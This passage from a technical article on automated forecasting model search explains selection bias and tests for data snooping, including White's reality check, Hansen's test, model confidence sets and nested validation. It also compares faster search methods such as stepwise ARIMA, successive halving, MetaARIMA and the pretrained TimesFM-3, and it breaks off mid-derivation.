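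Six weeks is very little data for choosing among 2,000 programs, but the search could use evidence from every state because the score covers 52 places and four horizons, or 1,248 forecasts in all. The effective number is much smaller, since infections rise and fall in many states together. The comparison with the Hub isn't entirely fair, because ERA used the admissions data as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the Hub's teams had to forecast from the figures available each week. Later corrections to the data may explain some of ERA's 10% advantage.

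Aygün and colleagues also had ERA rebuild eight of the Hub's models from short public descriptions, then combine them in pairs. On three held-out weeks in April 2025, 14 strategies beat the Hub's ensemble, and ten of these were hybrids. Two models appeared most often in the successful hybrids, one based on historical seasonal averages and the other on recent values. This fits the idea that a new candidate helps most when it captures a pattern the others miss. However, with 28 hybrids and only three test weeks, some of the 14 may have beaten the ensemble by chance.

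The quality of the candidates seems to matter more than their number. On a flu forecasting task, researchers compared a tree search of 128 programs with the best of 1,000 programs written independently.

| Language model | Best of 1,000 | Tree search of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
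| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 |

Tree search got the best validation scores with every language model while trying about an eighth as many programs, although the difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is within the usual variation between runs. Changing the language model often made as much difference as changing the search method. Because these are validation scores, they are optimistic and may exaggerate the real differences. Tree search could be especially prone to this because it repeatedly revises programs using the same validation data.

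The researchers also tested ERA on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks in seven domains, with data recorded at intervals from seconds to years. They tried both individual and aggregate selection. For individual selection, ERA searched 300 programs for each of 92 tasks, or 27,600 in total. The five largest tasks would have taken too much computing, so the researchers gave them the score of a naive seasonal forecast. Even so, the overall score beat every entry on the leaderboard of 18 May 2025.

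For the aggregate version, ERA wrote one program for all 97 tasks, using only basic software libraries. After a search of more than 1,000 candidates, the program's average error was 0.734 times that of the naive seasonal forecast. The finished program forecasts the level, trend, seasonality and calendar effects in turn, each from what the previous steps left unexplained. It has eight preset configurations, and a user picks the one that does best on validation data. The large search therefore happens once, using results from all the tasks, and each new data set requires comparing only eight configurations.

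Both versions used validation data during the search and a separate test set for the final score. But the aggregate program took several runs. After the first reached 0.82, the researchers allowed more configurations and advised the system to use a library of public holidays, which brought the score to 0.77. A final run of 500 programs reached 0.734. If test scores influenced any of the researchers' decisions between runs, the final figure is slightly too good. Google also compared ERA only with the May 2025 leaderboard. The organisers have since corrected the scoring and some of the data, and tightened the rules after finding that many pretrained models had seen test data, so these results don't show how ERA would rank under the new rules.

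## Testing the winner of a large search

A large search nearly always finds a candidate that scores better than the method already in use. Before switching to that candidate, our shop needs to know whether luck alone could explain the better score.

The usual check compares the new model with a *benchmark*, such as repeating last year's sales, and calculates a p-value. This is the probability of a lead at least this large if the new model were really no better than the benchmark. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as a success. The check works for a model that someone chose before looking at the data, but not for the winner of a search. Suppose the shop tries 100 independent models that are all exactly as good as the benchmark. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is

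$$1-0.95^{100} = 99.4\%$$

Even with 15 models, the chance is 54%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of candidates, so each of the 100 models would have to pass at 0.05%. This is safe but often far too strict, because most pools contain models that make nearly the same forecasts. If all 100 were copies of one model, they would pass or fail together, and the ordinary 5% test would still be right.

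### White's reality check

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) introduced a test that allows for similarity among the candidate models. It estimates how large a lead over the benchmark the best candidate would show by chance if no candidate were actually better. Leads are calculated from losses on forecasts of periods that the models had not seen.

1. For each candidate $k$ and period $t$, subtract the candidate's loss from the benchmark's: $d_{k,t} = L_{0,t} - L_{k,t}$. A positive difference means that the candidate did better.
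2. Average the differences over the $n$ periods and take the largest result, $V=\max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k$.
3. Build an artificial history of $n$ periods by drawing blocks of consecutive periods at random from the real one. Blocks preserve the tendency of bad months to follow each other. Every candidate gets the same blocks, so models that fail together in the real history also fail together in the artificial one.
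4. Average each candidate's differences over the artificial history, subtract its real average, and again take the largest result: $V^*=\max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar d^*_k-\bar d_k)$. The subtraction removes any real lead or deficit, so $V^*$ reflects luck alone.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of the $V^*$ values that are at least as large as $V$.

If 120 of 1,000 artificial histories produce a best lead as large as the real one, the p-value is 12%.

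White tried this on daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. He took 29 indicators that traders use, such as recent price trends, and built a regression from every possible set of three, which gave 3,654 candidates. He tested them on 758 days between 1991 and 1994 against a benchmark that predicted the average of past returns.

| Measure | Benchmark | Best of 3,654 | p-value ignoring the search | Reality check p-value |
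|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.006410 | 0.006373 | 10.7% | 36.7% |
| Direction forecast correctly | 50.8% | 54.7% | 0.36% | 20.4% |

Even if no candidate could beat the benchmark, a search of this size would find a record on direction as good as the best one here about one time in five. An analyst who saw only the model with that best record would have been almost certain that it worked.

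The Bonferroni correction would have multiplied the 0.36% by 3,654 and given a p-value of 100%. The reality check is milder because the candidates share indicators and their forecasts move together. Its result for direction is roughly what 63 independent candidates would give. White also tracked the p-value during the search. It fell whenever a new best model appeared and otherwise rose slowly, with modest flat stretches because many candidates made similar forecasts.

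The test takes little computing because it reuses the forecasts instead of refitting the models. In White's example, 500 artificial histories require about 1.4 billion additions, which a modern processor can do in seconds. More data make a good model easier to detect. With four times as many periods, the same average lead would double $V$, while the artificial maxima would stay about the same size.

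### Keeping poor candidates from weakening the test

Step 4 treats every candidate as if it were exactly as good as the benchmark. This protects against false successes, but terrible models can then keep the test from detecting a good one.

Suppose the shop has a steady model that beats the benchmark by 3 units, with a standard error of 1, and an erratic one that loses to it by 30 units, with a standard error of 10. Tested alone, the steady model would have a p-value of about 0.1%. In the reality check, the subtraction raises the erratic model to a tie with the benchmark. Its losses vary so much that it then beats the benchmark by more than 3 units in 38% of artificial histories, which raises the p-value to 38% even though nobody would have chosen the erratic model.

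In 2005 Peter Hansen, whose work on the winner's curse appears in section 4, published a solution called the *test of superior predictive ability*. Unlike the reality check, it divides each candidate's average lead by its standard error before taking the maximum, so erratic models no longer dominate. It also leaves clearly poor candidates below the benchmark in the artificial histories. With $n$ periods, a candidate counts as clearly poor if it trails the benchmark by more than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard errors, which is 1.7 for 60 periods and 1.9 for White's 758.

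In the example, the erratic model trails by three standard errors, so it keeps its deficit. It would need six standard errors of luck to match the steady model's lead of three, and the p-value falls back to about 0.1%. Forecasters can therefore add weak candidates to a pool without much harm to the test, although these may still affect which model wins.

### Returning a group of models

Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason developed the *model confidence set*, published in 2011, for forecasters who have no natural benchmark or who want to know which candidates they can't separate with the available data. The procedure first tests whether all the models in the pool are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the model with the worst standardised performance and tests the rest again. It stops when the test no longer rejects equal accuracy.

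At the 5% level, and with enough data, the surviving group contains the best model at least 95% of the time. More informative data leave a smaller group. With 15 similar candidates and only 12 months of errors, nearly all the candidates might well survive. The shop could then use whichever survivor takes the least time to fit.

Free software is available for these methods. *References*, the bibliography for a module of the Python package arch, lists papers on all three and on a stepwise method by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf. The stepwise method aims to identify every candidate that beats the benchmark, while the reality check only tests whether at least one does.

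### Trading rules and volatility models

Technical trading rules turn past prices into instructions to buy or sell, such as buying when an index rises above its 200-day average. A 1992 study applied 26 such rules to the Dow Jones index of American shares from 1897 to 1986 and found that every one beat holding cash.

Sullivan, Timmermann and White, in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (1999), objected that the 26 rules were themselves winners of a much larger search. Investors had been trying out rules for a century, and textbooks mostly include those that worked. The researchers therefore assembled 7,846 rules that investors might have tried, of types already in use during much of the period, and applied the reality check to all of them.

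The best rules still beat cash from 1897 to 1986 after this correction, but from 1987 to 1996 the p-value for the best rule was nearly 12%. Sullivan and colleagues also found no evidence that the rules beat the benchmark on S&P 500 futures, which began trading in the 1980s. Futures are a more realistic test because investors can trade them cheaply and easily bet on a fall.

The later results don't prove that the rules had stopped working. Ten years of data give a standard error about three times as large as 90 years do, so a rule with the same real advantage in both periods could pass the test only in the longer one. The benchmark was also cash, and share prices rose over the century, so a rule that held shares most of the time could beat it without predicting anything. To show skill at timing the market, a rule would have to beat buying shares and keeping them, a benchmark that White's paper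 also mentions.

The choice of data was decisive in a study of volatility, the typical size of price movements. A standard model, GARCH(1,1), forecasts the variance of the next day's return as

$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + \alpha\, r_t^2 + \beta\,\sigma_t^2$$

where $r_t$ is today's unexpected return, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance forecast for today, and $\omega$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are parameters to estimate. A large movement in either direction raises the forecast, which then fades back. Lunde and Hansen (2005), in *A forecast comparison of volatility models*, compared 330 models of this general type, using GARCH(1,1) as the benchmark.

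For the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar, they found no evidence that any of the more sophisticated models was better than GARCH(1,1). For IBM shares, GARCH(1,1) was clearly worse than models with a *leverage effect*, in which a fall in the price raises future volatility more than an equal rise does. A likely reason for the difference is that a fall in the mark is also a rise in the dollar, so an exchange rate has no natural downward direction. The extra models helped where they captured a pattern that GARCH(1,1) missed, as in section 5.

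Lunde and Hansen ran both the reality check and the test of superior predictive ability. The reality check had so little power on these data that it couldn't separate good models from bad ones. A forecaster who used only that test might have concluded that no model beat GARCH(1,1) for IBM either.

### Nested validation and a final test period

These tests correct for a search after it has happened. The alternative is to test the winning model on data that the search never used. An ordinary 5% test is then valid, because only one model is being tested.

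Setting aside a final test period takes the least computing. With 60 months of sales, our shop could run its whole search on the first 48, then test the winner once on the last 12. The test adds almost no computing, but it keeps the most recent fifth of the data out of the search. The shop can refit the winner to all 60 months before forecasting, which uses the last 12 months to estimate the model's parameters but not to choose the model.

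Twelve months also give an imprecise estimate of the model's error. Suppose its true average error is 10% and its monthly errors vary with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. Even if the monthly errors are independent, their average over 12 months has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the shop could easily measure 8% or 12%. The shop can also use these months as a test only once. If it dislikes the result, adds models and tests the new winner on the same 12 months, those months have become part of the search.

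*Nested validation*, the forecasting version of the nested cross-validation in section 4, repeats the entire search at several points in the past. With ten years of sales, the shop could run the search on the first five years and record the chosen model's errors in year six. It would then repeat the search on the first six years and test on year seven, and so on until it had tested on year ten. This gives five years of test errors instead of one.

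The search may choose a different model each time, so nested validation measures how well the shop's way of choosing works rather than the quality of any one model. It may also slightly underestimate accuracy, because the earlier searches had less data than the one the shop will run today.

The main drawback is the extra computing time. The search in section 1, with 15 candidates and eight forecast origins, takes 121 fits, so five past searches and today's take 726. Our retailer's monthly search of a million series takes 208 processor-hours, so five past searches would add 1,040 hours. Running them on a random 1% of the series instead would take about ten hours and still test the procedure on 10,000 products.

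### Inflated results in automated machine learning

*Automated machine learning*, or AutoML, is software that searches through types of models and their settings without a person guiding it. In *Winning by Peeking* (August 2026), Zhang and Zhao used their own program to show how badly a comparison can go wrong when the search uses the test data.

The program, Orcetra, appeared to beat two established systems, FLAML and AutoGluon. Each system had 60 seconds per dataset on 513 public datasets of general prediction tasks, not time series. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, compared with 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML. An ordinary test of Orcetra's wins and losses against FLAML gave a p-value of about $10^{-45}$.

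But Orcetra had scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result, while its rivals had chosen their models on training data and used the test data only once. Orcetra had also overrun its time limit, because it checked the time before starting each candidate but never interrupted one that was running. It used a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Both faults could favour Orcetra consistently across datasets, so the tiny p-value made chance an unlikely explanation for its lead but didn't show that the comparison was fair.

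Zhang and Zhao then repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. This time, Orcetra had to choose its model on separate validation data, an outside program enforced the deadline, and each system got an equal share of the processor. Orcetra's share of wins on these datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its lead over each rival was no longer statistically significant.

To isolate the effect of choosing on test data, the researchers scored the same searches in three ways on 104 datasets.

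| How Orcetra's model was chosen and fitted | Datasets won |
|---|---|
| Best on test data | 37.5% |
| Best on validation data | 32.7% |
| Best on validation data, then refitted to all training data | 40.4% |

Choosing the winner on test data added 4.8 percentage points. Setting aside validation data reduced the share of each dataset available for training during the search from 80% to 64%, and refitting the winner to the full 80% added 7.7 points.

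The bias in accuracy was small. It averaged 0.11 percentage points after two candidates and 0.27 after 80, about a fifth of what a formula for independent candidates predicted, because the candidates were scored on the same test data and so shared most of their chance errors. It still changed who won, since many contests were very close. Orcetra's median lead in the original classification tasks was only 0.10 points.

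Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal computing time. They didn't measure this part as directly, and the original searches may have tried more candidates, which would have increased the benefit of peeking. In an earlier comparison with a 30-second limit, Orcetra and FLAML typically used about the same time, yet Orcetra won on 78.4% of the datasets. Unequal time therefore can't explain all of Orcetra's original advantage.

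### Unreported trials and small gains

Every correction depends on a complete count of the models tried. Suppose an analyst reports the best of 15 independent models, with an uncorrected p-value of 1%. Correcting for 15 trials raises this to 14%. If the analyst had also tried and forgotten 185 others, the correct p-value would be 87%, but nobody could calculate that from the 15 models in the report.

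Good records can prevent this. White's method lets researchers continue one another's searches without sharing their forecasts, as long as they agree beforehand to use the same artificial histories and pass on the best result so far from each. Without records, a result may be impossible to check. Orcetra began as a system for forecasting events on a prediction market, and its public materials once claimed that it beat the market on 70% of about 2,000 predictions. Zhang and Zhao couldn't reproduce the figure because the individual predictions no longer existed. In one surviving test of 15 events, the system beat the market on one.

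A final test period has the same weakness if someone has looked at it before. Even a researcher who runs a single model may have chosen it because others reported that it did well on the same data.

A low p-value also doesn't mean the search was worthwhile. With as many series as our retailer has, even a tiny improvement can pass the test, and the p-value would be the same whether the search had taken 60 processor-hours or 3,550. A high p-value doesn't prove the new model is useless either, because a valuable improvement could fail the test with a year of data from one shop.

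## Ways of searching fewer candidates

Petropoulos and colleagues removed 11 of the 19 exponential smoothing models by hand to shorten the search, which works only if someone knows which models to remove. Software can instead keep the full pool but fit only some of the models, or spend less time on each fit. Some newer methods use results from other series to decide which models to try, or skip the search altogether.

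### Stepwise search

Hyndman and Khandakar count 480 possible seasonal ARIMA models even when $p$ and $q$ can't exceed 3 and $P$ and $Q$ can't exceed 1. Their algorithm, which R uses by default, fits a small share of the possible models.

1. Choose $d$ and $D$ with statistical tests.
2. Fit four starting models. For monthly data these are $(2,d,2)(1,D,1)$, $(0,d,0)(0,D,0)$, $(1,d,0)(1,D,0)$ and $(0,d,1)(0,D,1)$, with a constant if $d+D$ is at most 1. The one with the best score becomes the current model.
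3. Try the neighbours of the current model, of which there are up to 17. Eight change one of the four orders by one, four change $p$ and $q$ together, four change $P$ and $Q$ together, and one adds or removes the constant.
4. As soon as a neighbour scores better, make it the current model and go back to step 3. Stop when no neighbour is better.

The algorithm rejects any model that is nearly unstable or causes an error during estimation. It always returns a model, because the one without autoregressive or moving-average terms passes these checks.

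Suppose our shop runs it on a product without seasonality, and the tests call for one round of differencing. The scores below are invented.

| Stage | New models fitted | Best model so far | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 4 | (0,1,1) with constant | 409 |
| First neighbour of (0,1,1) | 1 | (1,1,1) with constant | 406 |
| Neighbours of (1,1,1) | 5 | (1,1,1) without constant | 404 |
| Neighbours without constant | 8 | (1,1,1) without constant | 404 |

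The search ends after 18 fits. An exhaustive search with $p$ and $q$ up to 5 would try 36 combinations of orders, each with and without a constant, or 72 fits. For monthly seasonal data, the default limits in R Documentation's *Fit best ARIMA model to univariate time series* allow 96 combinations in an exhaustive search, or up to 192 fits. The defaults also stop a stepwise search after 94 models, though it usually ends sooner.

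Because the search skips some models, it can stop at a *local best*, a model that beats all its neighbours but not every model in the pool. Suppose a café buys from the shop every four months, so sales resemble those of four months earlier but not those of the months between. A model with four autoregressive terms can capture this pattern. Models with one, two or three terms cannot, and each term that doesn't improve the fit adds about two points to AICc. A search that starts with no autoregressive terms may therefore stop before it reaches four.

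*Estimating the ARMA orders*, a page of online course notes, gives an example of a search that skipped a plausible simpler model. R searched for a model of a series named "ar2" and chose ARIMA(2,0,2), one of its four starting models, after trying the other three and the neighbours of (2,0,2). It did not try ARIMA(2,0,0), which is two steps away and which the name of the series suggests. All four estimated coefficients in the chosen model were smaller than their standard errors, often a sign that a simpler model would fit about as well. According to the notes, an exhaustive search may pick a different model.

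R used a second shortcut in that example. For series with more than 150 observations or a seasonal cycle longer than 12, it ranks the candidates by an approximate likelihood and computes the exact one only for the winner. The exact calculation raised the winner's AICc by at least 5.8 points, while two of its rivals were only 0.3 points apart. The ranking can be wrong unless the approximation shifts every model's score by about the same amount.

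Users can make the search more thorough. Comments in the function's source code, *R/newarima2.R*, recommend turning off both shortcuts for anyone with just one series and some time to spare. A newer function, described in R Documentation's *ARIMA {fable}*, lets users choose whether the search moves to a better neighbour immediately or compares all the neighbours first. Comparing them all takes more fits per step but finds the best neighbour. Neither change guarantees a better forecast. In the ARIMA experiment in section 3, larger exhaustive searches kept finding models with better scores, but the forecasts got slightly worse.

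### Coarser parameter values

Software can also save time within each fit by testing fewer parameter values. SAP's *Parameter Optimization* describes a routine for exponential smoothing that tries several combinations of the smoothing weights and keeps the one with the lowest mean absolute error. The user chooses a step size for the weights of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. With three weights, steps of 0.1 between 0.1 and 0.9 give $9^3=729$ combinations, while steps of 0.3 give 27.

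Nikolopoulos and Petropoulos defend this kind of rough search in *Forecasting for big data* (2018). They question whether the parameters that best fit past data also give the best forecasts, and estimate how much money a faster, rougher search would save. They found no significant loss of accuracy for simple exponential smoothing (see section 2).

A short calculation shows why the loss is so small. Suppose sales have a slowly drifting level for which the best smoothing weight is $\alpha$, but the software uses $a$ instead. The expected squared error one month ahead then rises by the fraction

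$$\frac{(a-\alpha)^2}{a(2-a)}$$

If the best weight is 0.25 and the grid offers only 0.2 and 0.3, the squared error rises by 0.7% with 0.2 or 0.5% with 0.3. The error rises more if the grid has steps of 0.3 and the best weight is 0.45, because the nearest choices are then 0.3, which raises it by 4.4%, and 0.6, which raises it by 2.7%.

Exact optimisation also misses the best weight, because it works from a limited sample. With 60 months of data and a true weight of 0.25, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.085. Rounding to the nearest tenth moves the weight by at most 0.05, so the shop's short history causes more error than the coarse grid.

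Gardner and Acar (2019), in *Fitting the damped trend method of exponential smoothing*, reached the opposite conclusion for the damped-trend method, which has more parameters. They note that large inventory systems often fit exponential smoothing by grid search, but they found that optimising the parameters made damped-trend forecasts significantly more accurate, whether the software minimised squared or absolute errors.

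The damping parameter is a plausible reason for the difference. In Section 1's example, a slope of five units a month adds 53 units over a year with a damping parameter of 0.98. A grid with steps of 0.1 must use 0.9, which adds only 32 units, or 1.0, which applies no damping and adds 60. The effect of an error in the damping parameter accumulates over the horizon, whereas simple exponential smoothing forecasts the same level for every future month.

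A coarse grid of parameter values can also exclude whole models. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) points out that fitting the damped-trend method usually produces one of its special cases, so the fit automatically selects a model. These special cases range from a random walk, which repeats the last value, to a fixed straight-line trend. On the M3 series, the best parameters described a genuine damped trend only about 43% of the time. Many of the special cases need a parameter of exactly 0 or 1, which a grid from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves out. If the software optimises the parameters properly, though, one damped-trend fit can replace part of a search over several models.

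There is less agreement about which error to minimise. Gardner and Acar usually got better forecasts by minimising absolute errors. Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, tried different error measures and starting values with three methods on 1,001 series, and were surprised to find that neither choice affected forecast accuracy. On that evidence, a retailer could more safely save time on starting values than on the parameters of a damped trend.

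### Successive halving

*Successive halving* fits every candidate to a small part of the data, drops the worse half, doubles the amount of data and repeats. With 64 candidates, the first round fits each one to 1/64 of the data, the second fits each of the 32 survivors to 1/32, and so on until one candidate is fitted to all the data. If computing time is proportional to the amount of data, each round takes as long as one full fit, so the seven rounds take as long as seven full fits, compared with 64 if every candidate were fitted to all the data.

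Real fits also include some fixed work, such as starting the optimiser, that takes the same time however little data is used. The seven rounds contain $64+32+16+8+4+2+1=127$ fits, so this work is done 127 times. If it makes up half the time of a full fit, halving takes as long as 67 full fits, slightly longer than fitting all 64 candidates to all the data.

For a single monthly series, the bigger problem is having too little data to divide. One sixty-fourth of our shop's 60 months is less than one observation. Even a 20-year history would give each candidate under four months in the first round, which is too short to judge any seasonal model.

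Two years of monthly data are still too few. *Foundation or Formula?* gave automatic ARIMA and ETS 24 months of data from two simulated seasonal processes. ARIMA never chose a seasonal model, and ETS chose one for 8.5% of the series from one process and for none from the other. AICc makes this worse because its small-sample correction for the additive model with trend and monthly seasonality from section 1 rises from 12.7 points with 60 observations to 78 with 24. Halving would therefore eliminate this model in an early round even if it was the best choice for the full series.

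A forecaster choosing settings for a global model can avoid the problem by using fewer series instead of shorter ones. Petropoulos and colleagues trained LightGBM on 50,045 series. One sixty-fourth of that set is still 782 series, each with its full history and seasonal pattern.

### Learning which models to try

All these methods start from scratch on each series. In *MetaARIMA*, Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares (2026) instead trained a program to predict which ARIMA orders will suit a new series. They trained it on the M4 competition data and tested it on the M1, M3 and Tourism collections.

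To build the training data for seasonal series, the researchers fitted models with 400 combinations of orders to every monthly and quarterly series in M4, allowing $p$ and $q$ up to 4 and the other four orders up to 1. They measured each model's error on held-back observations and marked the most accurate 25% of models for each series. They chose this target because many models are almost equally accurate, so which one ranks first is mostly luck.

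They also calculated 42 features of each series, such as the strength of its seasonality. They then trained CatBoost, the tree-based method from section 2, to predict from these features which orders would be in the best quarter. Similar orders tend to succeed and fail on the same series, so the researchers first compressed the 400 yes-or-no labels into 50 numbers, which let them train one model instead of 400.

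For a new monthly series, the program works as follows.

1. Calculate the 42 features and predict a score for each of the 400 combinations.
2. Put the combination with the highest predicted score on the shortlist.
3. Add the combination with the highest value of $0.75\,t - 0.25\,r$, where $t$ is its predicted score and $r$ is the highest correlation between its past errors and those of any model already on the list. Repeat until there are 25.
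4. Fit all 25 to the latest 48 months, drop the worse half by AICc, double the number of months and repeat until one is left.
5. Fit the winner to the whole series.

Step 3 keeps the shortlist from filling with near-copies. A candidate with a predicted score of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.98 gets 0.355. One with a predicted score of 0.74 and a correlation of 0.70 gets 0.380, so it goes on the shortlist first.

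The table compares MetaARIMA's errors (MASE) with those of automatic ARIMA, which uses stepwise search, and automatic ETS. The last column shows how MetaARIMA's error differs from that of automatic ARIMA.

| Data | Series | MetaARIMA | Automatic ARIMA | Automatic ETS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 617 | 0.871 | 0.916 | 0.906 | −4.9% |
| M1 quarterly | 203 | 1.703 | 1.688 | 1.661 | +0.9% |
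| M1 yearly | 181 | 3.820 | 3.791 | 3.957 | +0.8% |
| M3 monthly | 1,428 | 0.714 | 0.737 | 0.723 | −3.1% |
| M3 quarterly | 756 | 1.140 | 1.233 | 1.144 | −7.6% |
| M3 yearly | 645 | 3.090 | 3.131 | 2.695 | −1.3% |
| Tourism monthly | 366 | 1.166 | 1.217 | 1.257 | −4.2% |
| Tourism quarterly | 427 | 1.495 | 1.618 | 1.599 | −7.6% |
| Tourism yearly | 518 | 3.477 | 3.635 | 3.630 | −4.3% |

MetaARIMA beat automatic ARIMA on seven of the nine datasets. These gains are larger than the differences between most of the ARIMA pools in section 3, which suggests that which candidates are tried matters more than how many. MetaARIMA did worst on the yearly M3 series, where its error was 15% higher than ETS's. Yearly series are short and have only 50 possible orders, so there is less to learn from.

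Accuracy improved sharply as the shortlist grew from five candidates to about 20, peaked at 30, and then gradually declined. Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Another likely reason is that each added model has a lower predicted score or resembles one already on the list, so a long shortlist includes weaker models, one of which may have the best AICc by chance. Results were slightly worse without the diversity rule and very poor when models were chosen for diversity alone.

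The final selection has a weakness because the shortlist can mix models with different amounts of differencing, whose AICc scores aren't comparable (section 1). Hyndman and Khandakar also found that choosing the amount of differencing by AIC tends to produce too much. The learned shortlist may reduce these problems by leaving out unsuitable models before the final AICc ranking.

### How much computing the shortlist saves

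Cerqueira and colleagues measure computing effort by the number of observations processed, not in seconds. On the monthly M3 series, their method processed 4.8 million observations, 66% fewer than the 14.1 million that automatic ARIMA processed.

This probably exaggerates the saving. The figure for automatic ARIMA equals the result of fitting 94 models to every series, and 94 is the software's default upper limit for a stepwise search. MetaARIMA processed as many observations as fitting 32 models to the full series would. If the stepwise search typically stops after fewer than 32 models, as it did in our shop's example, it processes less data than MetaARIMA.

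The halving step didn't reduce the amount of data used here either. The series have an average of 105 months for training, so the second round already uses most of the history. Fitting all 25 shortlisted models to the full series would have used 3.8 million observations, while halving used 4.7 million. By the same arithmetic, halving reduces the total only when a monthly series has more than about 147 observations.

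Halving did improve the forecasts, though, since accuracy fell when the researchers replaced it with a single comparison on all the data. It may help by giving recent months more influence. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version that scored the models on random stretches of each series also did better than the single comparison.

Training the selector takes far more computing than using it. For the monthly version, fitting 400 combinations to each of 48,000 series takes 19.2 million fits, which process about 4.0 billion observations. If the selector avoids processing 6,500 observations for each new series, as the comparison on M3 implies, it must be used on about 620,000 series to save as much computing as its training used. That number rises to about 2.2 million if the stepwise search stops after 50 models on average. If the search stops after 32 or fewer, the selector never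 saves enough computing to offset its training, and only its better forecasts can justify the training.

Our retailer, with a million series a month, would pass 620,000 series in its first run and 2.2 million in its third. A small shop could use the trained selector that Cerqueira and colleagues have published instead of training one. But they warn that it may work less well on data unlike M4, such as products that sell only now and then. A retailer with many such products might have to train its own selector, although it could use a sample of its series to reduce the computation.

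### Replacing the search with a pretrained model

A pretrained forecasting model needs no search for each series. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, uses the same 330 million parameters for every series, so the user has no parameters to estimate and no candidates to compare. Its neural network takes a series in blocks of 32 observations and returns nine percentiles of the predicted distribution for each future month, from the 10th to the 90th.

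*Foundation or Formula?* tested TimesFM-3 without any tuning on 7,200 simulated series, which cannot have been in its training data. The series came from nine processes at four series lengths, making 36 scenarios, and each forecast covered 12 months. TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 scenarios, automatic ARIMA in ten and automatic ETS in two. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than ARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in nine.

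The differences were largest on seasonal data. On one seasonal ARIMA process with only 24 months of history, TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower than automatic ARIMA's. With 48 months or more, ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. ARIMA also does better on short non-seasonal series when given the true orders (see earlier sections), so much of the pretrained model's advantage there comes from avoiding order selection.

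TimesFM-3 was also more dependable. Its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in the same scenario, compared with 2.22 times for automatic ARIMA and 3.50 times for automatic ETS. Both of those higher ratios occurred in scenarios with 24 months of seasonal data. Without those scenarios, ARIMA's worst ratio falls to 1.62.

These ratios depend on the method used for comparison. In the scenario where ARIMA did worst, the best method was a naive rule that repeats last year's values, and the researchers had given it the 12-month cycle length. In a version with varied parameters, the classical methods had to detect seasonality from the data. The worst ratios were then 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA. ARIMA's ratio was lower because the naive rule had lost its advantage, not because ARIMA had improved.

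The differences were smaller on real data. The study forecast 1,000 monthly M4 series 18 months ahead, using either the full history of each series or only its most recent part.

| History used | TimesFM-3 | Automatic ARIMA | Automatic ETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 24 months | 1.046 | 1.175 | 1.129 |
| Last 48 months | 0.961 | 1.019 | 0.996 |
| Last 96 months | 0.942 | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| Full history | 0.929 | 0.939 | 0.966 |

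TimesFM-3's lead over ARIMA shrinks from 11% with two years of data to 1% with the full history. Google's documented training data exclude M4, but Google also trained the model on synthetic series it hasn't described in detail. To rule out memorisation, the study also forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. ARIMA had the lower average error on these series, 0.540 against 0.607, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average because it extended a recent movement, such as the interest rate cuts of 2024, too far.

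TimesFM-3 failed in two ways that would matter to a retailer. On simulated products with no sales in about 70% of months, its main forecast was close to zero, so a retailer who relied on it would run out of stock too often. Averaging its nine predicted points fixed this, but the result was no better than using the product's average past sales as the forecast. At horizons of 25 to 48 months, its worst case was worse than ARIMA's. On one simulated process that had levelled off near 200, its average forecast fell to 128 by the 48th month.

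The times below are for seasonal series with 96 observations. The last column scales them up to our retailer's million series.

| Method | Hardware | Seconds per series | Hours per million series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | One processor core | 2.370 | 658 |
| Automatic ETS | One processor core | 0.107 | 30 |
| TimesFM-3 | 12 processor threads | 0.047 | 13 |
| TimesFM-3 | One consumer graphics card | 0.025 | 7 |

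TimesFM-3 is much faster than an ARIMA search, even a stepwise one. But if it keeps all 12 threads busy, a million series take 157 thread-hours, about five times the processor time of automatic ETS. It needs a graphics card to offer a clear saving over ETS. These times also exclude the model's training on more than a trillion data points, which Google has already done.

The licence for the TimesFM-3 weights forbids commercial use, so our retailer would need a separate agreement with Google. The previous version, TimesFM-2.5, and Amazon's Chronos-2 both allow commercial use. But in the simulation, the worst ratio for TimesFM-2.5 was 2.18, only slightly better than the 2.22 of automatic ARIMA, and the worst for Chronos-2 was 2.75.

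## Combining the candidates instead of choosing one

So far, the software has fitted a pool of candidates and used the forecasts of only one. Averaging their forecasts lowers selection loss, because the result no longer depends on one noisy choice. But it doesn't reduce the computing needed, since the software still has to fit every model in the average.

Our retailer already fits 15 exponential smoothing models to each series in every search, so averaging all 15 forecasts would add little computing in the months when it searches. In the other months, the software would have to refit all 15 models instead of only the chosen one, which would bring the yearly total from the 750 processor-hours in section 2 back up to 2,500.

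### How quickly the gains run out

Suppose $N$ forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero in the long run. Each error has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average forecast is the average of the $N$ errors. To get its variance, add up the $N$ variances and the $N(N-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$, and divide by $N^2$:

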